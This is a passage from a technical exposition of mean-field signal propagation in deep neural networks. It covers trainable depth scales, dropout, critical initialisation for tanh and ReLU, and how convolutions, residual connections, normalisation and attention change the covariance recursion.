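Each layer therefore multiplies the squared gradient by $\chi_1$, the same factor by which it multiplies a small squared distance in the forward pass. In the ordered ReLU network from earlier ($\chi_1 = 0.75$), the squared gradient 20 layers below the output is 0.3% of its value at the output. In the chaotic erf network ($\chi_1 = 1.53$), the squared gradient at that depth is about 5,000 times its value at the output. Either imbalance makes it hard to find one learning rate that suits all layers.

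The derivation treats the weights in the backward pass as an independent copy, although the forward pass used the same weights to compute $z^{l+1}$, on which $\delta^{l+1}$ depends. Caesar shows this approximation is harmless for a gradient that starts in a random direction at the output. The backward pass uses the transposes of the weight matrices, and transposing a matrix does not change how much it lengthens or shortens a random vector. Over random draws of the weights, the squared length of such a gradient therefore has the same distribution as the squared distance between two similar inputs, even in narrow networks.

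Schoenholz and colleagues also followed the covariance between the gradients for two different inputs. Each layer multiplies this covariance by $\sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}[\phi'(u_1)\phi'(u_2)]$, the slope of the correlation map, so it decays over $\xi_c$ layers. The size of the gradients changes over $1/|\ln\chi_1|$ layers. These two scales are equal in the ordered phase but not in the chaotic phase. In the erf network, $\xi_c$ is 6.0 layers and $1/|\ln\chi_1|$ is 2.4 layers.

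To test the recursion, Schoenholz and colleagues drew random networks with 240 layers of 300 neurons and computed the gradients of a standard classification loss on MNIST, for weight variances from 1 to 4. The squared gradient changed exponentially from layer to layer over many orders of magnitude, vanishing in the ordered phase and exploding in the chaotic phase. The measured depth scales agreed with the prediction except near the critical point, and they attribute this discrepancy mainly to finite width. Caesar's finite-width correction supports this explanation. With the correction, the typical squared gradient in a critical tanh network of this shape with $\sigma_b^2 = 0.05$ falls to about a quarter of its starting value as it is propagated back through the layers, instead of staying constant.

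### Training runs at depths 10 to 300

Schoenholz and colleagues trained tanh networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 using either stochastic gradient descent (SGD) or RMSProp, which adapts the step size for each weight. They fixed $\sigma_b^2 = 0.05$ and varied the depth from 10 to 300 and $\sigma_w^2$ from 1 to 4. Searching in factors of ten, they chose learning rates of $10^{-3}$ for SGD up to a depth of about 200, $10^{-4}$ for SGD on deeper networks, and $10^{-5}$ for RMSProp. They plotted the training accuracy after set numbers of steps, which ranged from 200 to 14,000 for SGD on MNIST.

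On both data sets and with both optimisers, networks trained when their depth was below about $6\xi_c$. This bound is about 22 layers at $\sigma_w^2 = 1$ and infinite at the critical value, $\sigma_w^2 \approx 1.76$. Networks closer to the critical value also seemed to train faster. The networks eventually fitted their training data perfectly, with test accuracies of 98% on MNIST and 55% on CIFAR-10.

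Schoenholz and colleagues chose the number 6 by drawing the curves $\xi_c, 2\xi_c, \dots, 6\xi_c$ over a plot of training accuracy and judging which one bounded the trainable region; they did not derive it. At a depth of $6\xi_c$, a deviation from the limiting correlation has shrunk by a factor of $e^6 \approx 400$, and they write that it would be interesting to know why networks can still be trained after that much shrinkage. Their plots show accuracy after a fixed number of training steps and with only a few learning rates, so the plots partly measure how quickly a network trains rather than whether it can be trained.

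### Dropout removes the critical point

Without dropout, it is hard to tell from the runs which scale matters, because both $\xi_c$ and $1/|\ln\chi_1|$ diverge at the critical point. Dropout, a common way to reduce overfitting, separates the two scales. On each pass, it keeps each neuron's value with probability $\rho$ and otherwise sets it to zero, then divides the surviving values by $\rho$.

For a single input, dropout acts like a larger weight variance, $\sigma_w^2/\rho$. But suppose we send the same input through the network twice. The two passes drop different neurons, so identical representations at one layer have a correlation of only $1-h$ at the next, where

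$$h = \frac{1-\rho}{\rho\, q^*}\,\sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\phi(\sqrt{q^*}z)^2\big]$$

and $q^*$ is the settled variance with dropout. The correlation map now lies below the diagonal at $c = 1$, so $c = 1$ is no longer a fixed point. The curve crosses the diagonal at some $c^* < 1$ with a slope below 1, and $\xi_c$ is finite for every choice of variances. In a very deep network, two passes of one image end up no more alike than two different images.

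Experiments with dropout are the best evidence that training depends on correlations surviving, and not only on the size of the gradients. With dropout, the gradients can still have a stable size at any depth, because each pass is a pass through a network with a slightly larger weight variance. If stable gradients were enough, very deep networks near the critical point should still train. Schoenholz and colleagues repeated the MNIST runs with $\rho = 0.99$, 0.98 and 0.94. They call $\rho$ the dropout rate, but it is the probability of keeping a neuron, so these networks drop 1%, 2% and 6% of their neurons. Dropping even 1% limited the trainable depth to about 100 layers, and $\xi_c$ predicted the trainable region well at all three values. For $\rho = 0.99$ and $\sigma_b^2 = 0.05$, the recursion gives a largest $\xi_c$ of about 14 layers, so $6\xi_c$ is about 86.

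Fernandez Sarmiento (2026), in *Dropout Universality*, found that at the critical point, $\xi_c$ is proportional to $h^{-1/2}$ for smooth activation functions and to $h^{-1/3}$ for functions with a kink, such as ReLU. Weak dropout therefore reduces $\xi_c$ more in ReLU networks than in networks with smooth activations. With $\rho = 0.99$, a ReLU network without biases has a $\xi_c$ of only about 6 layers.

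The same formulas imply that spreading dropout evenly over the layers is the worst choice for propagation. In a smooth critical network, correlations decay at a rate proportional to the average of $\sqrt{h}$ over the layers, and for a fixed total of $h$ this average is largest when every layer has the same $h$. Fernandez Sarmiento recommends concentrating dropout in the first layers, based on a separate heuristic that early noise affects more of the network. In six-layer networks trained on CIFAR-10, moving a block of three dropout layers from the input end to the output end lowered the test accuracy from 43.1% to 39.5%. The propagation argument gives no reason to prefer either end, so this experiment supports the heuristic rather than the trainability hypothesis.

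### Critical networks that train poorly

Schoenholz and colleagues presented their condition as necessary, and later work shows that it isn't sufficient. In *Criticality versus uniformity in deep neural networks*, Bukva, de Gier and colleagues (2023) trained tanh networks with 100 layers of 784 neurons, initialized at many points along the critical line. On MNIST, at common learning rates, the networks did equally well up to a weight variance of about 2.5, and accuracy fell beyond that. At such variances, many neurons have outputs close to −1 or 1, where tanh is flat and the gradient nearly vanishes. With smaller learning rates, accuracy didn't drop until much larger weight variances, but training was slower.

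Ghavasieh, Vila-Miñana and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Physics of Deep Learning and Brains*, found a much smaller range of usable weight and bias variances for networks with 300 layers of 300 neurons. After ten passes through the MNIST training set, networks with little or no bias and a weight variance slightly above 1 had trained well. With a bias variance of only 0.006, networks did not train well at any weight variance. This is hard to reconcile with the older runs, in which near-critical networks of similar depth trained at $\sigma_b^2 = 0.05$. The learning rate and the length of training may explain part of the difference.

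Ghavasieh and colleagues explain their result by how sensitive the settled signal strength, $\sqrt{q^*}$, is to the weight variance. This sensitivity diverges only at the end of the critical line, where $\sigma_w^2 = 1$ and $\sigma_b^2 = 0$, and biases flatten its peak. Across bias variances, the weight variance at which the sensitivity peaked had a correlation of 0.98 with the weight variance at which MNIST training began to work.

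Caesar has a different explanation, which is that correlations in a critical network still converge slowly even though $\xi_c$ is infinite. After $L$ layers, the decorrelation is at most about $1/(\kappa L)$ for any pair of inputs, where $\kappa$ is half the second derivative of the correlation map at $c = 1$. For tanh at $\sigma_b^2 = 0.05$, $\kappa$ is 0.16, so every decorrelation is below about 0.02 after 300 layers.

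To test how much of this compression a network can undergo before it loses information about its inputs, Caesar sent 128 pairs of inputs, with decorrelations from 0.001 to 1, through random tanh networks and estimated how much information the final decorrelations contained about the initial ones. Along the critical line, the information stayed constant until $\kappa L$ reached about 2, and then fell. For 300 layers, this threshold corresponds to a bias variance of about 0.0003, which fits the result of Ghavasieh and colleagues. Networks can still train well above this threshold, as the 100-layer networks of Bukva and colleagues did at $\sigma_w^2 = 2$, where $\kappa L$ is about 26. Those networks were much wider relative to their depth, so random variation between neurons should have blurred the remaining differences less.

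Finite width also shifts the critical line. In a typical tanh network of width $N$ with $\sigma_b^2 = 0.05$, small distances neither grow nor shrink when the weight variance is about $8/N$ above its infinite-width critical value. *Revisiting Deep Information Propagation* (D'Inverno, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the boundary between order and chaos in finite networks is a fractal rather than a smooth line.

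The hypothesis is also limited to the start of training. Vock and Meisel (2025), in *Critical dynamics governs deep learning*, trained networks on MNIST from four common initialisations, and all the networks became chaotic during ordinary training. When they added a loss term that penalised departures from criticality, performance improved and no longer depended on the initialisation.

### A procedure for tanh and ReLU

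For tanh, one chooses the settled variance $q^*$. A larger $q^*$ makes the network more nonlinear but compresses differences between inputs faster. The steps below follow Caesar.

1. Choose $q^*$ for the depth, so that $\kappa L \approx 2$.
2. Set $\sigma_w^2 = 1/\mathbb{E}[\phi'(\sqrt{q^*}z)^2]$, which makes $\chi_1 = 1$.
3. Set $\sigma_b^2 = q^* - \sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}[\phi(\sqrt{q^*}z)^2]$, which makes $q^*$ the fixed point.
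4. Scale the inputs to an average square of 1 and give the first-layer weights variance $(q^*-\sigma_b^2)/d$, so that the signal starts at $q^*$.

The table gives the results for tanh.

| Suitable depth (approximate) | $q^*$ | $\sigma_w^2$ | $\sigma_b^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.82 | 2.00 | 0.104 |
| 12 | 0.57 | 1.76 | 0.050 |
| 30 | 0.31 | 1.47 | 0.013 |
| 95 | 0.14 | 1.24 | 0.002 |
| 290 | 0.07 | 1.13 | 0.0003 |

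ReLU has only one critical point, $\sigma_w^2 = 2$ and $\sigma_b^2 = 0$, which is the widely used He initialisation. Hayou and colleagues showed that correlations converge to 1 faster there than in critical tanh networks. Caesar estimates that critical tanh networks transmit 1.3 to 4.6 times as much information about input similarity as critical ReLU networks. Leaky ReLU slows the convergence by multiplying negative inputs by a slope $\alpha$ instead of replacing them with zero. Its critical weight variance is $2/(1+\alpha^2)$, and the convergence is slower when $\alpha$ is closer to 1.

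With dropout there is no critical point, so one can only compute $\xi_c$ from the recursion and keep the depth below about $6\xi_c$.

Caesar tested this procedure on MNIST with layers of 64 neurons, training 100 networks per rule and depth for two passes through the data. The full method, called Crinit, also adds a small correction for finite width.

| Initialisation | Test accuracy, 32 layers | Test accuracy, 96 layers |
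|---|---|---|
| tanh, PyTorch default ($\sigma_w^2 = 1/3$) | 11.4% | 11.4% |
| tanh, LeCun ($\sigma_w^2 = 1$) | 94.4% | 71.3% |
| tanh, He ($\sigma_w^2 = 2$) | 93.9% | 56.7% |
| tanh, steps above | 95.1% | 89.3% |
| tanh, Crinit | 95.2% | 90.3% |
| tanh, orthogonal weights, $\sigma_w^2 = 1$ | 95.4% | 94.3% |
| tanh, orthogonal weights, Crinit | 95.8% | 95.5% |
| ReLU, He ($\sigma_w^2 = 2$) | 91.0% | 49.1% |
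| leaky ReLU, Crinit | 94.0% | 92.5% (79 of 100 networks) |

The first row agrees with the hypothesis. With $\sigma_w^2 = 1/3$, $\chi_1$ is at most 1/3, so $6\xi_c$ is less than six layers. Networks of both depths did no better than always guessing the most common digit. The third row shows that $6\xi_c$ can overestimate the trainable depth. Without biases, $\sigma_w^2 = 2$ gives a $\xi_c$ of about 22, so 96 layers is only about $4.4\xi_c$, but none of the 100 networks reached 85% training accuracy. These networks were narrow and trained briefly, so some might have done better with longer training.

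Most of the gain came from the choice of $q^*$ and the first-layer scaling. The finite-width correction made no measurable difference to accuracy. The 21 leaky ReLU networks missing from the last entry diverged. All 100 trained at a third of the learning rate, reaching an average accuracy of 91.1%.

### The spread of the Jacobian's singular values

The condition $\chi_1 = 1$ fixes only the average effect of a network on small changes. The Jacobian is the matrix of slopes of all the outputs with respect to all the inputs, and its singular values are the factors by which it stretches or shrinks different directions. Pennington, Schoenholz and Ganguli (2018), in *The Emergence of Spectral Universality in Deep Networks*, calculate how these factors spread out with depth. Their average square is $\chi_1^L$. At $\chi_1 = 1$ the squares have variance

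$$L\left(\frac{\mathbb{E}[\phi'^4]}{\mathbb{E}[\phi'^2]^2} - 1 + s\right),$$

where $s = 1$ for Gaussian weights and $s = 0$ for orthogonal weights. An orthogonal weight matrix is a random rotation or reflection, here multiplied by $\sigma_w$, so it stretches every direction equally.

When the variance is large, changes in some directions nearly vanish while changes in others grow strongly, even if the average is close to 1. Keeping all the singular values close to 1 is called dynamical isometry. Pennington and colleagues cite earlier work in which tanh networks with orthogonal weights came close to it and learned orders of magnitude faster.

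ReLU networks can't achieve it. The variance is $2L$ with Gaussian weights and still $L$ with orthogonal ones, because about half the neurons are inactive and block the directions that depend on them. Orthogonal weights help much more in an erf network scaled to have slope 1 at zero. With 100 layers and $q^* = 0.1$, the variance is 103 for Gaussian weights and 3 for orthogonal ones. Lowering $q^*$ to 0.01 reduces these to 100 and 0.05, but makes the network almost linear at initialisation.

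This works for a fixed depth, but *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* (Combette, Pustelnik and Venaille, 2026) proves that it fails as the depth grows without limit. The paper studies the end of the critical line without biases, which it identifies as the only practical place where the output correlation still depends on the input correlation at infinite depth. For tanh, a short calculation shows why isometry fails there. Each layer reduces the variance from $q$ to about $q - 2q^2$, so the variance at layer $l$ is about $1/(2l)$. That layer multiplies small squared distances by about $1 - 2q = 1 - 1/l$, and the product of these factors over $L$ layers falls as $1/L$. The Jacobian therefore shrinks slowly with depth, even with orthogonal weights.

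Combette and colleagues show that orthogonal weights also remove the leading finite-width fluctuations, which are of order $L/N$ for Gaussian weights. In Caesar's 96-layer networks with $\sigma_w^2 = 1$, switching from Gaussian to orthogonal weights raised accuracy from 71.3% to 94.3%, a larger gain than any choice of variances achieved for tanh with Gaussian weights.

### Reshaping the kernel of the whole network

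One can also change the activation function, rather than choose the variances for a given one. *Rapid training of deep neural networks without skip connections or normalization layers* (Martens, Ballard and colleagues, 2021) does this with a method called Deep Kernel Shaping. Martens explained in a 2022 talk that setting the slope of each layer's correlation map to 1 only slows the loss of information. After 100 layers of critical ReLU, a correlation of 0.9 has become 0.997. The method therefore controls the correlation map of the whole network.

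It sets the biases to zero and requires this map to equal 0 at $c = 0$ and have a modest slope, such as 1.5, at $c = 1$. The map is convex, so it lies below the diagonal and above its tangent at $c = 1$. An input correlation of 0.9 therefore gives an output correlation between 0.85 and 0.9, at any depth. In a plain network of $L$ layers, each layer's map has slope $1.5^{1/L}$ at $c = 1$, which is 1.004 for 100 layers. By the earlier definition, such a network is slightly chaotic rather than critical.

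A slope of exactly 1 would preserve correlations, but only a linear network has that slope together with zero mean. Martens uses the largest slope allowed because nearly linear networks also train badly. Two further conditions fix the variance at 1 and set the slope of the variance map at that value to 1, so that finite-width errors in the variance don't grow from layer to layer.

To meet these conditions, the method shifts and rescales the input and output of the activation function by fixed constants. This makes tanh and softplus much closer to straight lines over the range of typical pre-activations. The network can still represent the same functions, since suitable weights and biases could undo the change.

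Martens and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet, a large set of photographs that is far harder to classify than MNIST. They used convolutional networks about 100 layers deep, with and without skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. With K-FAC, an optimiser that uses approximate curvature information, networks without skip connections or normalisation layers trained about as fast as a standard residual network, which has both, but generalised slightly worse. With SGD they trained more slowly than the residual network, and restoring the skip connections removed most or all of the difference, depending on the activation function. Schoenholz and colleagues had seen no obvious dependence on the optimiser, but they compared only SGD and RMSProp, neither of which accounts for how the effects of different weights interact.

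## Repeating the calculation for convolutions, residual connections, normalisation and attention

So far we have calculated $\chi_1$ only for plain stacks of fully connected layers. Image and language models also contain convolutions, skip connections, normalisation layers and attention, and each changes the covariance recursion. Skip connections and batch normalisation have the largest effects on nearby inputs. Skip connections can almost remove the exponential growth of the difference between such inputs, while batch normalisation makes this growth unavoidable in networks without skip connections.

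### Convolutions

A convolutional layer holds several values, called channels, at every position of an image. Each new value is a weighted sum over all channels at neighbouring positions, and the layer uses the same weights everywhere. For a single row of positions $\alpha$ and a filter that reaches $k$ positions to each side,

$$z_{i,\alpha}^{l+1} = \sum_{j=1}^{N}\sum_{\beta=-k}^{k} W_{ij,\beta}^{l+1}\,\phi(z_{j,\alpha+\beta}^l) + b_i^{l+1},$$

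where $N$ is the number of channels and each weight has variance $\sigma_w^2/((2k+1)N)$.

The number of channels takes over the role of width. Novak, Xiao and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Deep Convolutional Networks with Many Channels are Gaussian Processes*, proved that the output becomes a Gaussian process when the channels of all hidden layers grow together, even if the image stays small. Different channels become independent, but different positions in one channel don't, because they share weights. The covariance therefore needs two position indices:

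$$K_{\alpha,\alpha'}^{l+1}(x,x') = \sigma_b^2 + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{2k+1}\sum_{\beta=-k}^{k}\mathbb{E}\big[\phi(z_{\alpha+\beta}(x))\,\phi(z_{\alpha'+\beta}(x'))\big].$$

This is the fully connected recursion for each pair of positions, followed by an average over neighbouring pairs. For two nearly identical images whose variance has settled, the decorrelation $\varepsilon_\alpha$ at position $\alpha$ becomes $\chi_1$ times the average of $\varepsilon$ over the positions under the filter. Averaged over the whole image, a small decorrelation is still multiplied by $\chi_1$ at each layer, but a local change also spreads. For example, if two rows of 32 pixels differ at one pixel, with a decorrelation of 0.01 there, and if $\chi_1 = 1$ and the filter is three pixels wide, the largest decorrelation after 20 layers is about 0.001. At great depth, the decorrelation is 0.0003 everywhere.

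*Dynamical Isometry and a Mean Field Theory of CNNs* (Xiao, Bahri and colleagues, 2018) showed that convolutional networks have the same phase diagram as fully connected ones, but a separate depth scale for each spatial frequency. Even at criticality, only spatially uniform information gets through a very deep network. In the 32-pixel example, the slowest non-uniform pattern fades over about 78 layers, and a pattern that repeats every four pixels fades in less than one.

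This loss shows up in test accuracy. Xiao and colleagues trained critical tanh networks with 32 to 8,192 layers on CIFAR-10, using orthogonal weights with equal variance across the filter. All fitted the training data perfectly except the deepest, which they stopped training early. Test accuracy still fell with depth, until it was barely better than that of a fully connected network.

Their remedy is to give all the initial variance to the weights at the centre of the filter and start the others at zero. Every frequency then has an infinite depth scale at criticality, because the network initially treats each position separately. With orthogonal weights at the centre, 10,000-layer networks without skip connections or normalisation reached 99% on MNIST and 82% on CIFAR-10. Test accuracy stopped improving after tens or hundreds of layers. A 50-layer network that didn't shrink the images in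 its first layers reached 89.9% on CIFAR-10.

### Flattening or pooling

The last part of the network has to turn values at $P$ positions into one output. It can flatten them into a long vector with separate weights for each position, or it can pool them by averaging over positions. If $C_{\alpha,\alpha'}(x,x')$ is the covariance after the last activation function, the two kernels are, apart from the factor $\sigma_w^2$ and the bias term,

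$$\text{flattened:}\ \ \frac1P\sum_\alpha C_{\alpha,\alpha}(x,x'), \qquad \text{pooled:}\ \ \frac{1}{P^2}\sum_{\alpha,\alpha'} C_{\alpha,\alpha'}(x,x').$$

When an image is shifted sideways by one pixel, the flattened kernel compares each pixel with its neighbour, so the outputs for a finely textured image and its shifted copy can be only weakly correlated. The pooled kernel compares every position in one image with every position in the other. If the image wraps around at the edges, the shift only reorders the terms, and the two outputs have a correlation of exactly 1.

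Pooling also improves predictions. *Infinite attention* (Hron, Bahri and colleagues, 2020) reports a CIFAR-10 test accuracy of 65.5% for a flattened Gaussian process and 77.9% for a pooled one. But pooling requires about a million covariances for each pair of 32 × 32 images, instead of 1,024. Novak and colleagues avoid computing these by estimating the kernel from many random finite networks.

The flattened kernel uses only covariances between matching positions, which would be the same if every position had its own independent weights. Novak and colleagues conclude that without pooling, weight sharing has no effect on the Gaussian process. Weight sharing does help finite networks trained by gradient descent, and the best of these clearly outperformed the corresponding Gaussian processes. The kernel at initialisation therefore does not capture everything that makes convolutional networks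 perform well.

### Residual connections

In the residual networks that *Field theory for optimal signal propagation in ResNets* (2023) studies, layer $l$ computes

$$h^l = h^{l-1} + \rho\,\big[W^l\phi(h^{l-1}) + b^l\big],$$

where the bracket is the residual branch and $\rho$ sets its strength. The new weights have mean zero and are independent of $h^{l-1}$, so the cross terms vanish and the covariances add:

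$$K^l(x,x') = K^{l-1}(x,x') + \rho^2\big(\sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}[\phi(h(x))\phi(h(x'))] + \sigma_b^2\big).$$

The variance now grows at every layer instead of settling to a fixed value. For two nearby inputs, each layer multiplies the squared distance between them by $1 + \rho^2\chi$, where $\chi = \sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}[\phi'(\sqrt q z)^2]$ at the current variance $q$. This factor is never below 1, so small distances and gradients cannot vanish.

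With tanh and $\rho = 1$, the squared distance grows more slowly than exponentially with depth. The variance rises roughly in proportion to the layer number $l$, which pushes more neurons onto the flat parts of tanh, and $\chi$ falls as $1/\sqrt l$. The logarithm of the squared distance is a sum of terms that shrink at this rate, so it grows as $\sqrt L$. Yang and Schoenholz (2017), in *Mean Field Residual Networks*, found the same rate for gradients. In their simplest tanh network, the squared gradient grows by a factor of about $e^{1.06\,\sigma_w\sqrt L}$. Quadrupling the depth therefore squares this factor, rather than raising it to the fourth power as it would in a plain network.

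Correlations between distant inputs also change more slowly. Once the variance is large, tanh acts almost like the sign function, so each branch adds a term with correlation $\frac2\pi\arcsin c$, if there are no biases. The running correlation is an average over all the layers so far, and one more layer moves it by only about

$$\frac1l\Big(\frac2\pi\arcsin c - c\Big).$$

The correlation therefore decays as a power law in depth, $l^{-(1-2/\pi)} \approx l^{-0.36}$, rather than exponentially. Halving a small correlation requires a network almost seven times deeper.

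Skip connections don't prevent exponential growth in ReLU networks. With $\rho = 1$ and no biases, each layer multiplies both the variance and small squared distances by $1 + \sigma_w^2/2$, so small decorrelations hardly change while the values keep growing. In simulations by Yang and Schoenholz, the values in ReLU networks exceeded the largest number the computer could represent after around 100 layers.

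### Scaling the branch by $1/\sqrt L$

With $\rho = 1/\sqrt L$ and constant $\chi$, the squared distance grows by a factor of $(1+\chi/L)^L$, which stays below $e^\chi$ at any depth. In a ReLU network with $\sigma_w^2 = 2$, the variance grows by a factor of at most 2.7, instead of $2^L$. Two inputs that start uncorrelated end with a correlation of about 0.25, compared with 0.996 after 100 layers of the plain critical network.

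*Stable ResNet* (2020) shows that such scaling keeps gradients stable even at infinite depth and that the limiting kernel can still represent any continuous function. Scaling layer $l$ by $1/\sqrt l$ instead gives polynomial rather than bounded growth, because the factors $1+\chi/l$ multiply to roughly $L^\chi$. *Exact Convergence Rates of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2019) finds polynomial growth under this scaling for the kernel that governs training in very wide networks.

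To compare decorrelations at a fixed $\chi_1$, it helps to shrink the skip path slightly so that the variance stays at $q^*$:

$$h^l = \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\;h^{l-1} + \rho\,\big[W^l\phi(h^{l-1})+b^l\big].$$

The correlation map becomes $(1-\rho^2)\,c + \rho^2 f(c)$, where $f$ is the map of the plain network. Each layer then multiplies a small decorrelation by $1 + \rho^2(\chi_1 - 1)$. The table shows how an initial decorrelation of $10^{-6}$ changes over 50 layers at $\chi_1 = 1.2$.

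| Network | Factor per layer | Growth over 50 layers | Final decorrelation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1.2 | 9,100 | about 0.009 |
| Residual, equal weights ($\rho^2 = 1/2$) | 1.1 | 117 | 0.00012 |
| Residual, scaled branch ($\rho^2 = 1/50$) | 1.004 | 1.22 | 0.0000012 |

An equally weighted skip path halves the per-layer growth factor's excess over 1, but growth is still exponential in depth. With the scaled branch, the total growth is about $e^{\chi_1-1}$ for any large number of layers. The same scaling also limits shrinkage in ordered networks. At $\chi_1 = 0.8$, 50 plain layers shrink a decorrelation to about 0.001% of its starting value, while 50 layers of the scaled residual network shrink it only to 82%.

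Experiments support a depth-dependent scale, though not always because it keeps gradients level. Yang and Schoenholz trained grids of residual networks on MNIST. For tanh, the largest weight variance that still gave the best test accuracy fell in inverse proportion to depth, as the gradient formula predicts. For ReLU, the best networks were those just short of numerical overflow, where gradient growth and the distances between inputs were both largest, so keeping gradients level would have been the wrong goal. None of these networks had convolutions or normalisation, so the results may not carry over to standard residual networks.

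### Batch normalisation

During training, batch normalisation takes each neuron's pre-activations across a batch of $B$ inputs, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. The response to one input then depends on the other inputs in the batch, so the calculation has to follow the full $B \times B$ covariance matrix instead of a 2 × 2 one.

*A Mean Field Theory of Batch Normalization* (Yang, Pennington and colleagues, 2019) repeats the calculation for fully connected networks with batch normalisation. With most common activation functions, the covariance matrix converges to a symmetric state in which all pairs of inputs have the same correlation. Near that state, the squared gradient grows exponentially backwards through the layers for every non-constant activation function. Changing the initial variances doesn't prevent this growth, because the normalisation cancels their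 effect.

For ReLU and large batches, the growth factor is $\pi/(\pi-1) \approx 1.467$ per layer, or about $2\times10^8$ over 50 layers. This equals $\chi_1$ for the mean-subtracted ReLU, because subtracting the mean over a large batch has the same effect. Batch normalisation therefore makes a critical ReLU network chaotic.

Batch normalisation makes even a network without activation functions chaotic. Yang and colleagues sent two batches of 64 points through a deep linear network with batch normalisation. The batches differed in a single point, yet their representations grew steadily less alike with depth. The changed point alters the mean and standard deviation that each layer uses to normalise the other 63, so their representations change even though the inputs are the same. After training, networks normally use stored averages instead, so a point's representation no longer depends on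 the rest of its batch.

In line with the theory, very deep networks with batch normalisation and no skip connections failed to train from common initialisations. Shallower ones can train despite the large initial gradients, because the gradients differ much less between layers after a single optimisation step. Making the activation functions more linear reduces the gradient explosion but doesn't eliminate it.

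### Layer normalisation

Layer normalisation computes the mean and standard deviation over the neurons of a layer, separately for each input. In a very wide random network, the mean of the pre-activations is zero and their variance is $K(x,x)$, so the kernel simply becomes

$$\frac{K(x,x')}{\sqrt{K(x,x)\,K(x',x')}}.$$

Layer normalisation replaces the covariance with the correlation and creates no link between inputs. It matters for nearby inputs only because it fixes the variance of the next activation function's input. Without biases, $\chi_1$ becomes $\mathbb{E}[\phi'(z)^2]/\mathbb{E}[\phi(z)^2]$ for a standard Gaussian $z$, whatever the weight variance. A ReLU network is then always critical. In the chaotic erf network with $\sigma_w^2 = 4$, layer normalisation lowers $\chi_1$ from 1.53 to 1.23.

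### When attention gives a Gaussian process

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, split a text into $n$ tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a vector $h_a$ for each. An attention layer lets the tokens exchange information. It computes from each vector a query $W_Q h_a$, a key $W_K h_a$ and a value $W_V h_a$, and outputs for token $a$ a weighted average of all the values:

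$$\sum_{i=1}^n A_{ai}\,W_V h_i, \qquad A_{ai} = \frac{e^{G_{ai}}}{\sum_j e^{G_{aj}}}, \qquad G_{ai} = \frac{(W_Q h_a)\cdot(W_K h_i)}{\sqrt d}.$$

Here $d$ is the dimension of the queries and keys. Each set of the three matrices is called a head, and a layer usually combines several heads.

With one attention head, the output doesn't become Gaussian, however wide the vectors are. The table of scores $G$ is $n \times n$ at any width, and it stays random. Every component of the output uses the same random attention weights $A$, so the output is a mixture of Gaussians, as in a network with one narrow layer. Hron and colleagues proved that the output converges to a Gaussian process if the number of heads also goes to infinity, because the next matrix then sums over many independent sets of attention weights. In their simulations at width 1,000, the output was clearly non-Gaussian with one head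 and close to Gaussian with 100.

Dividing the scores by $d$ instead of $\sqrt d$ also gives a Gaussian process, even with one head. But if the queries and keys have independent weights, all the scores then tend to zero, so every token gets weight $1/n$ and attention reduces to averaging. Hron and colleagues avoid this by setting $W_Q = W_K$ at initialisation.

With many heads, the kernel at token $a$ of text $x$ and token $b$ of text $x'$ is

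$$K_{ab}(x,x') = \sigma_V^2\sum_{i,j}\tilde K_{ij}(x,x')\,\mathbb{E}\big[A_{ai}(x)\,A_{bj}(x')\big],$$

where $\tilde K$ is the covariance of the vectors entering the layer and $\sigma_V^2$ combines the variances of the value and output weights. As with convolutions, each layer mixes positions, but now the mixing weights depend on the input.

### Rank collapse

Averaging makes tokens more alike. When all the tokens of a text have nearly the same vector, up to scale, the matrix of their vectors is close to a rank-one matrix. Researchers call this rank collapse.

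In the simplest case, the query and key weights are small, so attention averages uniformly over the tokens. Without a skip connection, one layer makes all tokens identical. With a skip connection, each layer adds the same random vector to every token, so the differences between tokens stay the same while the part they share grows. For 100 initially uncorrelated tokens, with $\sigma_V^2 = 1$ and no other layer types, the average of the token vectors starts with 1% of the variance of a single token, and each layer doubles the variance of this average. The correlation between tokens is 0.98 after 12 layers and differs from 1 by only $6\times10^{-6}$ after 24. If we multiply each attention branch by $1/\sqrt{24}$, the variance of the average grows by a factor of only 2.7 over 24 layers, and the final correlation is 0.02.

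Noci, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2022) showed in *Signal Propagation in Transformers* that rank collapse makes the gradients of the query and key weights vanish. This happens because an average of identical values is the same for any attention weights, so changing $W_Q$ or $W_K$ has no effect on the output. Noci and colleagues prevent the collapse by scaling the residual branches according to depth.

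Collapse is worse in longer texts. The weights in each row of $A$ sum to 1, so it always has an eigenvalue of 1, whose eigenvector is uniform across tokens. In a long random context the other eigenvalues are much smaller. *Mind the Gap* (2024) identifies this gap as a cause of collapse within a single layer. If tokens start with correlation 0.3 and the attention scores have variance 1, one attention layer without a skip path raises the correlation to about 0.983 in a text of 100 tokens and to 0.998 in one of 1,000. *Mind the Gap* proposes subtracting the uniform direction from every attention matrix.

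Large query and key weights avoid the averaging, but they make each token attend to only one or a few others. Normalising the queries and keys prevents this opposite failure, which is called entropy collapse.

The fully connected layers between attention layers can also keep tokens from collapsing together. They act on each token separately, so their correlation map also applies to pairs of tokens, and when $\chi_1 > 1$ they push similar tokens apart. In *Geometric Dynamics of Signal Propagation Predict Trainability of Transformers* (2024), Cowsik, Nebabu and colleagues treat the tokens as interacting particles. They find that the particles always collapse without fully connected layers, and they derive necessary and sufficient conditions on the initial variances and branch strengths for a deep transformer with these layers to be trainable.

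Dropout also keeps tokens distinct, because it removes different components from each one. *Transformers Get Stable* (2024) includes this effect in its theory, as well as the scaling of branches by one over the square root of the number of layers. A safe initialisation does not guarantee that tokens will stay distinct during training, since *Force without transmission* (2026) induced rank collapse in small language models as they trained.

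### Similar tokens and similar texts

The similarity between different tokens of one text, $K_{ab}(x,x)$, can behave very differently from the similarity between matching tokens of two texts, $K_{aa}(x,x')$. Rank collapse concerns the first, and sensitivity to a small input change concerns the second.

In the uniform-attention example with $\rho = 1$, two unrelated texts whose tokens are all uncorrelated remain uncorrelated with each other after 24 layers, even though the tokens within each text become nearly identical. This is because each text's tokens collapse to that text's own average. If the second text is instead a copy of the first with one of its 100 tokens replaced by an unrelated one, the two averages have a correlation of 0.99. After the collapse, the two texts' tokens at each position also have a correlation of 0.99, up from 0 at the replaced position and down from 1 everywhere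 else.

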